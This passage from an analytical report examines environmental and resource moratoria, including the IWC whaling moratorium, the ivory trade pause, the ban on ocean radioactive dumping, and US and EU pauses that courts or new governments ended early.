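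A moratorium's sponsors could make research more likely to affect their decision by saying in advance what result would change their minds. The striped bass states did this in 1985, when they agreed on the number of young fish that would let them relax their rules. Swiss legislators could have promised in 2005 to vote on rules for GM crops if three seasons of trials found that GM wheat did no more harm to insects and soil than ordinary wheat. Such a promise would not have bound a later parliament, but anyone who broke it would have had to explain why. If the sponsors had been unable to agree on a result that would end the moratorium, voters would at least have known in 2005 that the 12 million francs of research was unlikely to decide the matter.

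## Whether the pause produced new institutions: whaling, ivory and radioactive waste

A pause can also give governments time to build an institution, such as an inspectorate, to manage the activity once it resumes. This usually requires the agreement of people who hope the activity never resumes, and they can help keep it stopped by leaving the institution unfinished. Governments spent more than ten years on inspection rules for commercial whaling and nine years on a procedure for approving ivory sales, and finished neither. They gave up trying to settle whether dumping radioactive waste at sea was safe, and banned the practice.

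### Zero catches and a review by 1990

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) began in 1946 as an association of fifteen whaling nations. It sets catch limits in a rulebook called the Schedule, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Through the 1960s the commission ignored its own scientists and set limits too high, as Herzog and Parson describe, and whale stocks kept shrinking. Countries that opposed whaling then joined, and in 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Abstentions don't count toward the total, so the moratorium needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

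The whaling moratorium, paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, set commercial catch limits for every stock at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts. The commission promised to keep the paragraph under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it would assess the decision's effects on whales and consider changing the paragraph and setting limits above zero.

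The paragraph set a date by which the commission had to consider other limits, but it did not require the commission to set any, so the zero limits continue by default.

Members also disagreed about what the pause was for. The IWC's own history of the talks mentions differing views on whether whaling was acceptable at all, which better science could not help resolve, as well as scientific uncertainty that made it hard to agree on catch limits.

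### A formula for safe catches

The commission's old method for setting limits required scientists to know things about each stock that they could not measure well, so they argued over the assumptions. Their replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only two kinds of data: surveys that estimate how many whales there are, and records of past catches. It works roughly as follows:

1. A computer model, similar to the growth equation for fish stocks, starts with a stock's size before whaling and subtracts each year's recorded catch.
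2. The computer tries many combinations of original size and growth rate, and gives more weight to those that match the surveys.
3. It calculates a catch limit for each combination. If the stock is at or below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. Otherwise, the limit is 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P, where P is the number of whales now, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ is a measure of how fast the stock can grow.
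4. The final limit is a little below the middle of the resulting range, so that uncertainty tends to reduce the catch.

Suppose a stock once had 100,000 whales and now has 70,000, and μ is 2%. The third step gives a limit of 672 whales a year, or about 1% of the stock. If there are only 60,000 whales, the limit falls to 216, and at 54,000 it is zero.

The scientists took more than eight years to develop the procedure, largely because they tested it against their own possible mistakes. They simulated whale populations to check whether it would still protect the whales if whalers had misreported past catches or a disaster suddenly killed many of them. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013), by a Japanese fisheries researcher who supports whaling, cites a member of the scientific committee who said that the same standard would close almost every fishery in the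 world. The procedure would still have allowed some catches of minke whales, which are small and numerous.

The scientists reported in 1990 that some stocks could support hunting, but governments refused to lift the moratorium until they had new management rules. The scientific committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993. Several delegates praised the work, but the commission did not adopt it. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that the commission had treated unanimous recommendations "with such contempt" that he could not justify asking colleagues to continue. The commission accepted the procedure the next year but attached a condition that kept it from being used.

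### The inspection rules

The IWC's 1994 *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* made the formula part of a package that also required an effective inspection system, fuller guidelines for whale surveys and a way to keep total catches within the limits. Nobody could use the formula until the whole package was in the Schedule, so supporters needed three-quarters of the votes for the inspection rules as well.

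Governments had good reason to want inspectors, since a safe catch limit is of little use if crews can exceed it undetected. They had recently learned that the Soviet Union had concealed many of its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales.

Seven years later, delegates still disagreed about how many boats should carry international observers, how to track the boats, how to trace whale meat on the market and who should pay. In 2004 the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise. The moratorium would end on a fixed date, and for perhaps the first five years countries could hunt commercially only in their own waters. Most boats would carry inspectors and observers, and governments would keep DNA records so officials could check whether meat came from a legal catch.

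Some governments thought this was a good start, while others considered the checks too weak or objected to sharing the cost. They also disagreed about whether adopting the rules should end the moratorium. Unless it did, a whaling country would get nothing in return for accepting costly inspections. But if it did, a country that opposed all whaling would be helping to bring whaling back by agreeing to the rules.

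In 2005 Japan proposed a version of the rules that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast but received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. The commission then voted 25 to 3 to keep talking, with 28 abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the commission planned no further work on the rules.

Morishita counts more than 40 meetings over more than ten years and says that whenever his pro-whaling side accepted a condition, its opponents added another. Countries that opposed whaling blamed his side for resisting international observers and the cost of enforcement. The record partly supports him. The 1994 list did not mention animal welfare or whaling for research, but the 2004 package covered both. In 2006, several governments rejected a code of conduct for research whaling because they wanted to abolish such whaling, which would have required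 changing the 1946 treaty. But animal welfare was not a new demand. In 1979, Britain had already made better killing methods a condition for resuming whaling.

### The ten-year truce

At the same 2006 meeting, supporters of whaling won a simple majority for a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". The vote was 33 to 32, according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The declaration had no legal effect, but the vote showed that neither side could count on controlling the commission.

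After more than two years of further talks, the chair and vice-chair put forward the IWC's *Proposed Consensus Decision to Improve the Conservation of Whales* (2010). For ten years, the moratorium would remain in the Schedule, but countries already whaling could continue under the commission's control. They would give up their separate legal grounds for whaling and accept lower catches, observers, vessel tracking and DNA checks. No other country could start whaling. Governments would use the ten years to settle their differences, and the arrangement would then expire. The chair and vice-chair expected everyone to dislike the sample catch limits.

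Governments could not agree on it. The hardest issues were catch limits, including those for the Antarctic, and whether to allow international trade in whale meat. In Morishita's view, opponents of whaling chose to preserve the appearance of a ban rather than accept a real reduction in the number of whales killed. He also suggests that campaign groups wanted the conflict to continue because it brought in donations, but he offers no direct evidence of that motive.

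A better reason to refuse was that the commission would have been approving non-subsistence whaling for the first time since 1982, and the whaling countries could have cited that approval when the ten years ended. A government that expected demand for whale meat to keep falling might reasonably have preferred to wait. But waiting meant that whaling continued with no international inspectors or agreed limits.

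### Four legal ways to keep whaling

The whaling countries had less need of a finished rulebook because the 1946 treaty gave them other ways to hunt.

| Route | Main user | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Objection within 90 days of a decision | Norway | The decision does not bind a country that objects. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. |
| Reservation on joining | Iceland | Iceland left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that some members dispute, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. |
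| Permits for scientific research | Japan | Each government issues its own permits. |
| Leaving the commission | Japan | Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. |

Japan also objected to the moratorium at first, and killed 5,519 whales under that objection from the 1985/86 season through 1987. It withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to bar its boats from American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan then continued whaling under research permits. It killed 273 minke whales in the next Antarctic season, and its annual catch there had grown to 866 whales by 2005/06. In all, Japan killed 17,637 whales under these permits between 1987 and 2019.

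Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling program at the International Court of Justice in 2010. In 2014 the court ruled that Japan had not issued the permits for scientific research, because the planned catches were not reasonable in relation to the program's stated aims. It did not rule out research whaling in general. Japan suspended the hunt, then started a new program that proposed to kill up to 333 minke whales a year until 2027, according to a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling.

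In 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow commercial hunting of species with healthy populations. It lost by 41 votes to 27, according to The Canary's *A big win for whales* (2018), and left the next year. Japan has since hunted commercially only in its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, according to eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*. By leaving, Japan gave up its vote and its Antarctic hunt, but the commission lost any say over Japan's catch limits. In 2024 Japan launched a new factory ship and added fin whales, the second-largest species, to its commercial quota.

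Norway has set its quotas with the commission's own formula, which shows that the eight years of work produced something usable, but it can choose its own settings. The commission's scientists had offered versions meant to leave stocks at between 60% and 72% of their original size in the long run. Norway started with the most cautious, 72%, then changed to 66% in 2003 to avoid a large cut in its quota, and to 60% in 2005. The EIA says that Norwegian boats have not had to carry an electronic monitoring device since 2023. If the commission had finished its inspection rules and Norway had accepted them, other governments would have had a say in both the settings and the monitoring.

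### Catches and recovery

Catches fell steeply but never reached zero. By the figures in IWC's *Total catches*, whalers killed 6,361 whales commercially or under research permits in 1986, 288 in 1991 and 1,921 in 2005, counting each Antarctic season toward the year it began. These numbers exclude the subsistence hunts that the moratorium exempts. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) puts the total for Japan, Norway and Iceland at more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024. At the 1986 rate, whalers would have killed that many in about seven years.

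The moratorium does not explain the whole reduction. Demand for whale meat was already declining, and Norway's whalers now regularly catch much less than their quota because fishing pays better. Catches would probably have fallen without the moratorium, though perhaps not as far or as fast.

Some whales have recovered well. The commission's scientists have reported humpback populations growing by about 10% a year in several areas, and The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reports that about 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to their Antarctic feeding grounds. Antarctic blue whales remain scarce, and the North Atlantic and North Pacific right whales are in danger of extinction.

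The recovery is weaker evidence that the moratorium worked than campaigners often claim, because the commission had already banned the hunting of humpback and blue whales worldwide in 1966, twenty years before the moratorium began, and of fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. In 1986 Japan and the Soviet Union were killing mostly minkes, which had never been as depleted. The moratorium may still have helped the larger species. The Soviet fleet had secretly killed protected whales while hunting legally for others, and an illegal catch is harder to hide when almost no ships are whaling.

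### A temporary measure or a lasting norm

Morishita argues that the moratorium was always a temporary management measure. Paragraph 10(e) mentions new catch limits and does not condemn whaling. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year pause, and in 1981 the British delegate said Britain had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". The commission also created an Antarctic sanctuary in 1994, where it prohibited commercial whaling regardless of whale numbers. Morishita takes this as evidence that paragraph 10(e) fell short of a prohibition. But the sanctuary could also have been a safeguard in case supporters of whaling ever won enough votes to lift the moratorium.

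Most members now treat the moratorium as a lasting norm. In 2018, the commission adopted *The Florianópolis Declaration on the Role of the International Whaling Commission*, which eight Latin American governments had proposed. The declaration noted how whale research and international law had changed since 1946, and it reaffirmed the moratorium. In 2024, the commission passed another resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The European Union had proposed the resolution in response to Japan's expansion of commercial whaling.

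Morishita answers that such resolutions express only the views of a simple majority at one meeting. That is correct, but it applies equally to the declaration his side won by one vote in 2006. His argument about what the commission agreed to in 1982 is stronger. Still, the text never required the commission to set new limits, so members who have since decided that whaling is wrong can keep the limits at zero without breaking the rule, even though several of the original supporters described a different policy.

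The commission returned to the question in Hobart, Australia, between September 27 and October 2, 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial whaling, and Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* links its position to Japanese aid, which the country's own commissioner put at more than $200 million over two decades. Aid on that scale may well influence the country's position, but a small island state can also have its own reasons to defend the right to use marine resources.

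According to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day without a vote, so the moratorium stands. A separate proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had at several earlier meetings. OceanCare's *IWC70* reports that Antigua and Barbuda tried unsuccessfully to block the commission's budget. Each side can still stop the other from changing the Schedule, as it could in 2006.

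### Nine years without ivory proposals

The ivory pause was narrower because it suspended only requests to trade, and the trade itself was already illegal. Members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, had banned the international ivory trade from 1990, but later relaxed the rules for elephants in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. These countries had large elephant herds and wanted to sell their stockpiles of ivory, some of it from animals that had died naturally. Kenya and other African countries feared that any legal sale would help smugglers pass off illegal ivory as legal, and wanted a 20-year pause.

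The two sides made a deal in 2007:

- The four countries could hold one more sale. They did so in late 2008, selling about 100 tonnes to buyers from China and Japan.
- For nine years after the sale, nobody could propose further trade in ivory from these four countries.
- A CITES committee would design a "decision-making mechanism" for any future ivory trade, for members to approve by 2013.

The pause covered only the elephant populations that were already under looser trade rules. In 2010, Tanzania and Zambia asked for the same rules for their elephants and for permission to sell their ivory stockpiles. Members refused, but the requests showed that the deal had not ended the dispute over ivory sales.

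The mechanism was meant to set agreed conditions for ivory sales, so that governments would not have to fight over each one. In 2012, consultants suggested a central organization that would sell ivory on behalf of the producing countries, much as a single company had once dominated diamond sales. But poaching had risen sharply since the deal, and many governments no longer wanted to discuss how a legal trade might work. People also disagreed about whether the 2008 sale had made poaching worse. The committee could not agree on a proposal, and in 2013 members gave it three more years to produce one.

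At their 2016 meeting in Johannesburg, with a year of the nine-year pause remaining, members voted against continuing work on the procedure. The four countries had refrained from proposing further ivory sales in return for one sale and a procedure, but they got only the sale. Supporters of the decision could reply that the poaching crisis had changed the situation since 2007, and that designing a market might encourage people to hoard ivory.

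The pause lapsed in November 2017, with little effect. Southern African countries could again ask to sell ivory, but the trade ban remained the default, and any new sale still needed a two-thirds majority. When they asked in 2019, members rejected the request.

### The end of radioactive dumping

From the 1940s to the early 1980s, several countries dumped radioactive waste in the ocean. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping the most dangerous kind, such as spent reactor fuel, but allowed governments to keep dumping low-level waste. Most scientists thought this posed little risk to the environment. Greenpeace began campaigning against the dumping in 1978, and Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states also came to oppose it.

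In 1983 the parties adopted a two-year voluntary moratorium on dumping while experts assessed the risk. Greenpeace doubted that an assessment would persuade governments determined to dump, and said that dumping also raised political, social and moral questions. By that reasoning, an assessment that found the risk low would not have satisfied opponents of dumping.

In 1985, the experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste. The parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel to report by 1993 on political, legal, economic and social questions as well as scientific ones. This wider scope made it much less likely that any single finding could settle the matter.

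Compliance with the dumping moratorium was uneven. Britain planned to carry on dumping but had to stop when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. In 1993, a Russian report revealed that the Soviet Union had routinely dumped waste while officially denying it. That October, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister said this was legal because the moratorium was voluntary and Russia had never joined it.

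The panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm from past dumping. But its reports also included general statements about protecting the sea, so both sides could quote them. By then, governments had mostly changed their positions for other reasons. Japan, which had once hoped to dump in the Pacific, now supported a permanent ban, as did the United States.

In November 1993 the parties voted to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste, with a review every 25 years. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained, but nobody voted against it. Britain, France and Japan observed the ban but still argued that ocean disposal was the best environmental choice for low-level waste. If they were right, the ban protected people from a small risk at sea by moving the waste to more expensive sites on land.

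Russia objected to the ban and said it would go on dumping. It changed its plans after Japan promised money for a plant in eastern Russia that could process the waste, and in 2005 it withdrew its objection. The plant probably did more to stop Russian dumping than another scientific assessment would have, since Russia had waste to get rid of and few other places to put it.

### Who gains from leaving the work unfinished

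| Pause | What governments were supposed to produce | What applied in the meantime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Inspection and enforcement rules | Zero catch limits, apart from whaling under exemptions | Talks collapsed in 2006 |
| Ivory proposals | A procedure for approving sales | A ban on trade | Members abandoned the work in 2016 |
| Radioactive dumping | An agreed assessment of the risk | A voluntary suspension | A ban in 1993, without agreement on the risk |

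In the first two cases, opponents of the activity could get most of what they wanted by withholding agreement, and they could do so in good faith. A delegate who thinks whaling is cruel has no reason to settle for weak inspections and can always find a real flaw in a draft. The United States and Mexico, by contrast, completed their rules for shared oil reservoirs because both expected to drill and stood to lose something from further delay.

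Radioactive waste turned out differently because the main holdouts could give up dumping at sea and dispose of the waste on land. By 1993, no government cared enough about dumping to vote against the ban. Whaling countries had no such alternative, and Japan and Norway considered whaling a matter of principle.

A better agreement could list every element of the future institution at the start, so that neither side could add conditions later. The whaling commission tried this with its 1994 list, but the list came twelve years after the moratorium and used phrases such as "effective" inspection, which people could interpret as they liked. The ivory deal named a deadline but hardly described the mechanism.

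A deadline would also work better if both sides lost something by missing it. Delay favors companies that want to mine under the seabed treaty's two-year rule, while it favors opponents of whaling under paragraph 10(e). A rule between the two might have allowed small catches, set by the scientists' formula and monitored by international observers, if governments had not agreed on a full set of rules by 1995. That would have given opponents of whaling a reason to negotiate strict rules in time, and whalers a reason to accept them in exchange for larger catches.

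But such a rule might have prevented the moratorium from passing. In 1982 the delegates of Spain, St. Lucia and Seychelles said that they were not voting for a total or permanent ban, while other supporters wanted one. If two of the 25 supporters had voted no, the proposal would have failed. Leaving the next step vague kept the coalition together, but it also left the commission without an agreed purpose for the rules it spent the next decade trying to write.

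## Moratoria ended early by courts and new governments

The whaling moratorium has lasted forty years partly because its opponents need a three-quarters vote to lift it. National moratoria are easier to end. A landowner or company can ask a court to strike one down, and a new government can often revoke it by executive action.

In court, opponents usually argue that a pause takes their property without compensation, that the government lacked reasons or authority for it, or that it unlawfully delays decisions the government has to make. (The competition case against Brazil's soy traders was different, because it challenged an agreement between companies.)

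### Compensation for a building freeze at Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, is known for its clear water. Roads and buildings keep rain from soaking into the ground, and the runoff carries nutrients into the lake, where they feed algae. In 1980 the two states, with Congress's approval, told the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency to set environmental standards within 18 months and adopt a land-use plan within a year after that.

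The agency soon realized it would miss these deadlines. In August 1981 it stopped most building on the land that produced the worst runoff. It finished the standards about two months late. Two years after the pause began it still had no plan, so it imposed a second, stricter pause until April 1984. The two pauses lasted 32 months in total.

About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, along with an association of local landowners. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court had already held that a regulation counts as a taking if it permanently removes all economic use of the land. The owners argued that the agency had removed all economic use of their lots for 32 months and owed them compensation for that period.

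In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. They reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as space, so a court has to compare the loss from a temporary prohibition with the value of the whole property, including its future use. The land regains its value when the prohibition ends.

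Suppose a lot is worth $100,000 because its owner can build on it, and money a year from now is worth 5% less than money today. A 32-month delay costs the owner about $12,000. The majority would compare that with $100,000 and see a partial loss. The owners wanted the Court to look only at the 32 months, during which their loss was total. The majority thought this was circular, because it would turn every building permit delay into a total loss for as long as the delay lasted.

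Under the Court's ruling, a moratorium can still be a taking, but a judge has to weigh the circumstances, including how long the pause lasts and what the owners could reasonably have expected when they bought the land. The Tahoe owners chose not to argue their case on that basis. They might have lost if they had, because the trial court found that people around the lake waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it.

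The majority also worried that if officials had to pay for every pause, they might rush their planning or stop using moratoria. Landowners would then have a reason to build before a plan took effect. People who announce fishing closures in advance worry about the same kind of rush.

The Court cautioned that any moratorium longer than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but it declined to make this a rule, since the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed 32 months. It left fixed limits to state legislatures. An American agency that wants a pause of more than a year is therefore safer if it can show what work it did during that time.

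Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the three dissenters, counted the building ban as lasting almost six years instead of 32 months. California had sued to block the new plan on the day the agency adopted it, and a court order then prevented building until a revised plan replaced that one in 1987. In the example above, a six-year delay costs the owner about $25,000. Rehnquist pointed out that the "permanent" ban in the Court's earlier case had lasted less than two years. He also argued that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the land for six years.

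His comparison with a lease is hard to rebut from the owner's point of view. It also raises the question of whether a series of short moratoria should count as one long one, which the majority left open because the Court had not agreed to hear it. Many pauses that governments have repeatedly extended would be much harder to defend if they were counted that way.

### Reasons for a drilling suspension

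On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil leak that lasted almost three months. President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend safety measures. The department reported on May 27 and the next day suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. It halted work on 33 wells and stopped considering drilling permits in water deeper than 500 feet.

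Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies. On June 22 a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the suspension. His ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), relied on a law that lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions by government agencies. Feldman found several gaps between the department's evidence and its order:

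- The department's report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the suspension applied from 500 feet.
- The report did not analyze the danger at the other 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- The department had not estimated how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing in the report explained why the suspension should last six months.
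- It had not considered stopping rigs individually until each one met the new requirements.

The department had also implied that seven outside experts endorsed the suspension. Five of them, and three other experts, said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed proposed a six-month pause only on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

The companies won in court but gained almost nothing. Within a week, a senior official told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming, so the companies had little reason to pay for restarting work. On July 12 the department withdrew the first order and issued another with the same scope, a fuller explanation and much more evidence. Feldman doubted that the department had reconsidered, since it could have made almost all of the new order's points in May.

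Feldman later held the department in contempt and approved about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed his decision by two votes to one in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013). The majority noted that Feldman had faulted the department for failing to explain itself but had not prohibited a new moratorium, even an identical one. The dissenting judge warned that the ruling would encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders.

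The companies had also argued that the department had no authority to stop all deepwater drilling for six months, but neither court decided that question. The appeal judges said that an injunction based on lack of authority would have made it "a very different case". An agency can replace a poor explanation with a better one, as the Interior Department did in 20 days, but it cannot give itself a power that the legislature withheld.

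### Rules first, investigation later

The Interior Department lifted the second suspension on October 12, seven weeks before the November 30 deadline (DuBois, 2010, *Obama lifts drilling moratorium; new deepwater wells to flow*). The department cited progress on safety rules, more equipment for responding to spills and better ways to contain a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well (Department of the Interior, 2010, *Salazar*). Engineers had sealed the leaking well in September, which freed the ships and crews working on it to respond to another accident.

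Two weeks earlier the Department of the Interior had issued two rules, which it described in *Salazar Announces Regulations to Strengthen Drilling Safety* (2010). The first set requirements for cement, steel casing and drilling fluids, tightened oversight of blowout preventers (the valves and blades meant to shut off a well), and required independent experts to review each well design. The second required companies to run a safety management program that the industry had treated as voluntary.

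After the moratorium ended, a company could resume drilling only once its chief executive had certified that it complied with the rules and it had shown that it could promptly get equipment to contain a blowout. The government also planned to inspect each deepwater operation first. As of February 2011 it had approved no new deepwater permits, according to AAPG Explorer's *Disaster Unmitigated*, and companies were moving rigs to other parts of the world. In practice, the pause therefore lasted at least several months longer than the official one, and some of the drilling probably moved abroad.

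Environmentalists thought the department had acted too soon. NRDC's director argued in *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) that the pause should continue until investigators knew what had caused the explosion. Obama had appointed a national commission to find out, but it did not report until January 11, 2011, three months after the pause ended.

The commission blamed mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also concluded, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, that these failures put the safety culture of the whole industry in doubt. Feldman had found this kind of evidence missing in June, when he asked whether one flawed rig made every rig dangerous. If the commission had reported first, the government could have defended a general suspension more easily.

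The department could reasonably argue that it did not need a full investigation to require the measures it had already identified, such as better cement and more reliable shut-off equipment. But it left other measures for later, including a second set of blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and it gave up whatever pressure the suspension put on companies to accept them.

The first of the commission's 15 recommendations, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports, was to create a safety agency completely separate from the office that leases the seabed. The Minerals Management Service had both regulated drilling and collected the revenue from it. The Interior Department had ordered its breakup in May 2010, and by the end of 2011 three separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue collection.

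On July 10, 2026, the Department of the Interior partly ended that separation by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, though it left the revenue office independent. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, officials argued that the disaster had resulted mainly from company failures rather than the old agency's structure, and that the safety regulations remained in force.

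The commission did blame companies for the immediate causes, but it still put a separate safety agency at the top of its list. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who investigated the old system have warned that the merger could weaken oversight. The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, which lawmakers complained about in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Huffman).

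### Europe's undeclared halt

On June 24, 1999, eleven European Union countries said they wanted to suspend approvals of new GM products until the EU had new safety rules, according to edie's *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium*. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, but applications stopped reaching a final decision because a group of five governments, the European Commission, or both held them up.

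In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization over the EU's approval procedures for biotech products. The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but a WTO panel disagreed in September 2006. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's record of the case, the panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up. The moratorium broke a rule in the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that requires governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel found such delays for 24 of the 27 products that the three countries had listed.

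The panel rejected their other claims against the moratorium, including the claim that the EU should have based it on a risk assessment. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental treaties, the panel treated the moratorium as a choice to postpone decisions, not as a safety measure, so the rules on scientific evidence did not apply to it.

The EU had also relied on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on GM organisms that sets a general limit of 270 days for decisions but lets governments take longer if they need more information. The panel refused to take the protocol into account because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it.

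Some European countries had also banned products that the EU had already approved, and the scientific rules did apply to these bans. The panel ruled against all of them because the countries had not based them on proper risk assessments. The countries also could not use the exception for provisional measures, which Japan had tried to use for its fruit-testing rule, because there was enough evidence to carry out an assessment.

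CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium* points out that the panel did not decide whether GM products were safe or whether they differed from conventional ones. The panel also did not question the EU's right to assess risks before approving them. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the Oakland Institute, a critic of the complaint, argues that governments could still justify a moratorium in some circumstances. That seems right, but the ruling gives little guidance about which circumstances. A government that openly suspended approvals for two years to finish a particular study would have a better answer to a charge of undue delay than one that denied it was delaying anything.

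The ruling came too late to end the moratorium. The EU had approved a product after the panel was set up, so the panel recommended no action on the general halt. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament that opposes GM crops, writes in *No GMOs in our fields or on our tables* that the delay ended in 2004 with new laws on labeling and tracing GM products. So supporters of the moratorium had obtained much of what they were waiting for before they lost the case. The three complaining countries then repeatedly extended the EU's deadline to comply. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later the two sides suspended the proceedings.

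### Coal leasing and a review that stopped

A new government can end a pause without proving that it was unlawful. On January 15, 2016, Interior Secretary Sally Jewell paused most new coal leasing on federal land, which supplied about 40% of the country's coal. Her department planned to spend about three years reviewing how the leasing program affected the climate and whether taxpayers were getting a fair price. Companies could keep mining under existing leases, which the department said held enough coal for about 20 years.

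Obama had only a year left in office, so the review could finish only if his successor let it continue. In January 2017 the department published a preliminary report on the questions it would study and possible reforms, such as higher royalties. On March 29 the new secretary, Ryan Zinke, revoked the pause and stopped the review.

Environmental groups, several states and the Northern Cheyenne Tribe sued, arguing that the department should have studied the environmental effects of resuming leasing before it ended the pause. In April 2019 a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, agreed but did not restore the pause. The department then wrote a short assessment that found no significant effects. In August 2022 Morris ruled the assessment inadequate and reinstated the pause until the department did a better one.

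By then, President Biden's interior secretary, Deb Haaland, had revoked Zinke's order without restoring Jewell's pause. In February 2024 an appeals court held that her decision had left nothing for Morris to decide, and it threw out his ruling. The pause had been in force for about 14 months under Obama and Trump and another 18 by court order. The total of about 32 months was the same length as the Tahoe moratoria, but nobody finished the review that the pause was meant to allow.

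### Gas exports and a study that served both sides

On January 26, 2024, the Biden administration paused decisions on new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States. The Energy Department wanted to update the studies it used to judge whether exports were in the public interest. Exports it had already approved could continue.

Louisiana and 15 other states sued, and on July 1 a federal judge in Louisiana, James Cain, blocked the pause. He found the states likely to show that the department had exceeded its authority and had not justified stopping its reviews. But he did not order the department to approve any particular project. At the end of August it approved exports from one plant on the Mexican coast, and it kept working on the study. As with deepwater drilling, an injunction against the policy could not make officials issue permits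 quickly.

The department published the study on December 17, 2024. It estimated that unlimited exports could raise American wholesale gas prices by about 30% by 2050 and cost the average household more than $100 a year. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm presented the findings as a reason for caution. Five weeks later, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the department to resume its reviews.

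The new administration kept the study. It extended the public comment period to March 2025 but conditionally approved a large export project in Louisiana in February, before that period ended. In May it published its response to the comments and concluded that the study supported more exports, partly because they would increase national output.

The study's results gave some support to both readings. Exports can make the country richer overall while raising household bills, and the results could not establish how much weight each effect should get. The Biden administration had not said beforehand how large a price increase would justify refusing a project, which made it easier for the next administration to present the study as support for its own policy.

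### When a pause outlives the government that made it

| Pause | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | Where the work stood when it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building at Lake Tahoe | A two-state agency | 32 months | Plan finished, then blocked in court and replaced in 1987 |
| Deepwater drilling | The interior secretary | Four and a half months | New safety rules issued; national commission still investigating |
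| EU biotech approvals | Nobody formally | At least four years | New labeling and tracing laws adopted |
| Federal coal leasing | The interior secretary | 14 months, then 18 months by court order | Review abandoned after a preliminary report |
| Gas export approvals | The Energy Department | Five months until the injunction, a year until Trump's order | Study published; public could still comment |

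The coal and gas pauses were easy to end because the executive branch had imposed them without legislation. Interior Secretary Jewell started the coal pause by signing an order, and Secretary Zinke ended it the same way. Pauses that Congress writes into law usually last longer, as the offshore leasing riders did under four presidents.

The drilling reforms also differed in how easily they could be undone. The department put its safety requirements into regulations, which it says are still in force in 2026. It separated its leasing and safety bureaus by a secretary's order, and a later order merged them again. An agency that wants to weaken a regulation normally has to propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. A new secretary can still remove the regulations, but that takes more time and better arguments than reversing an order.

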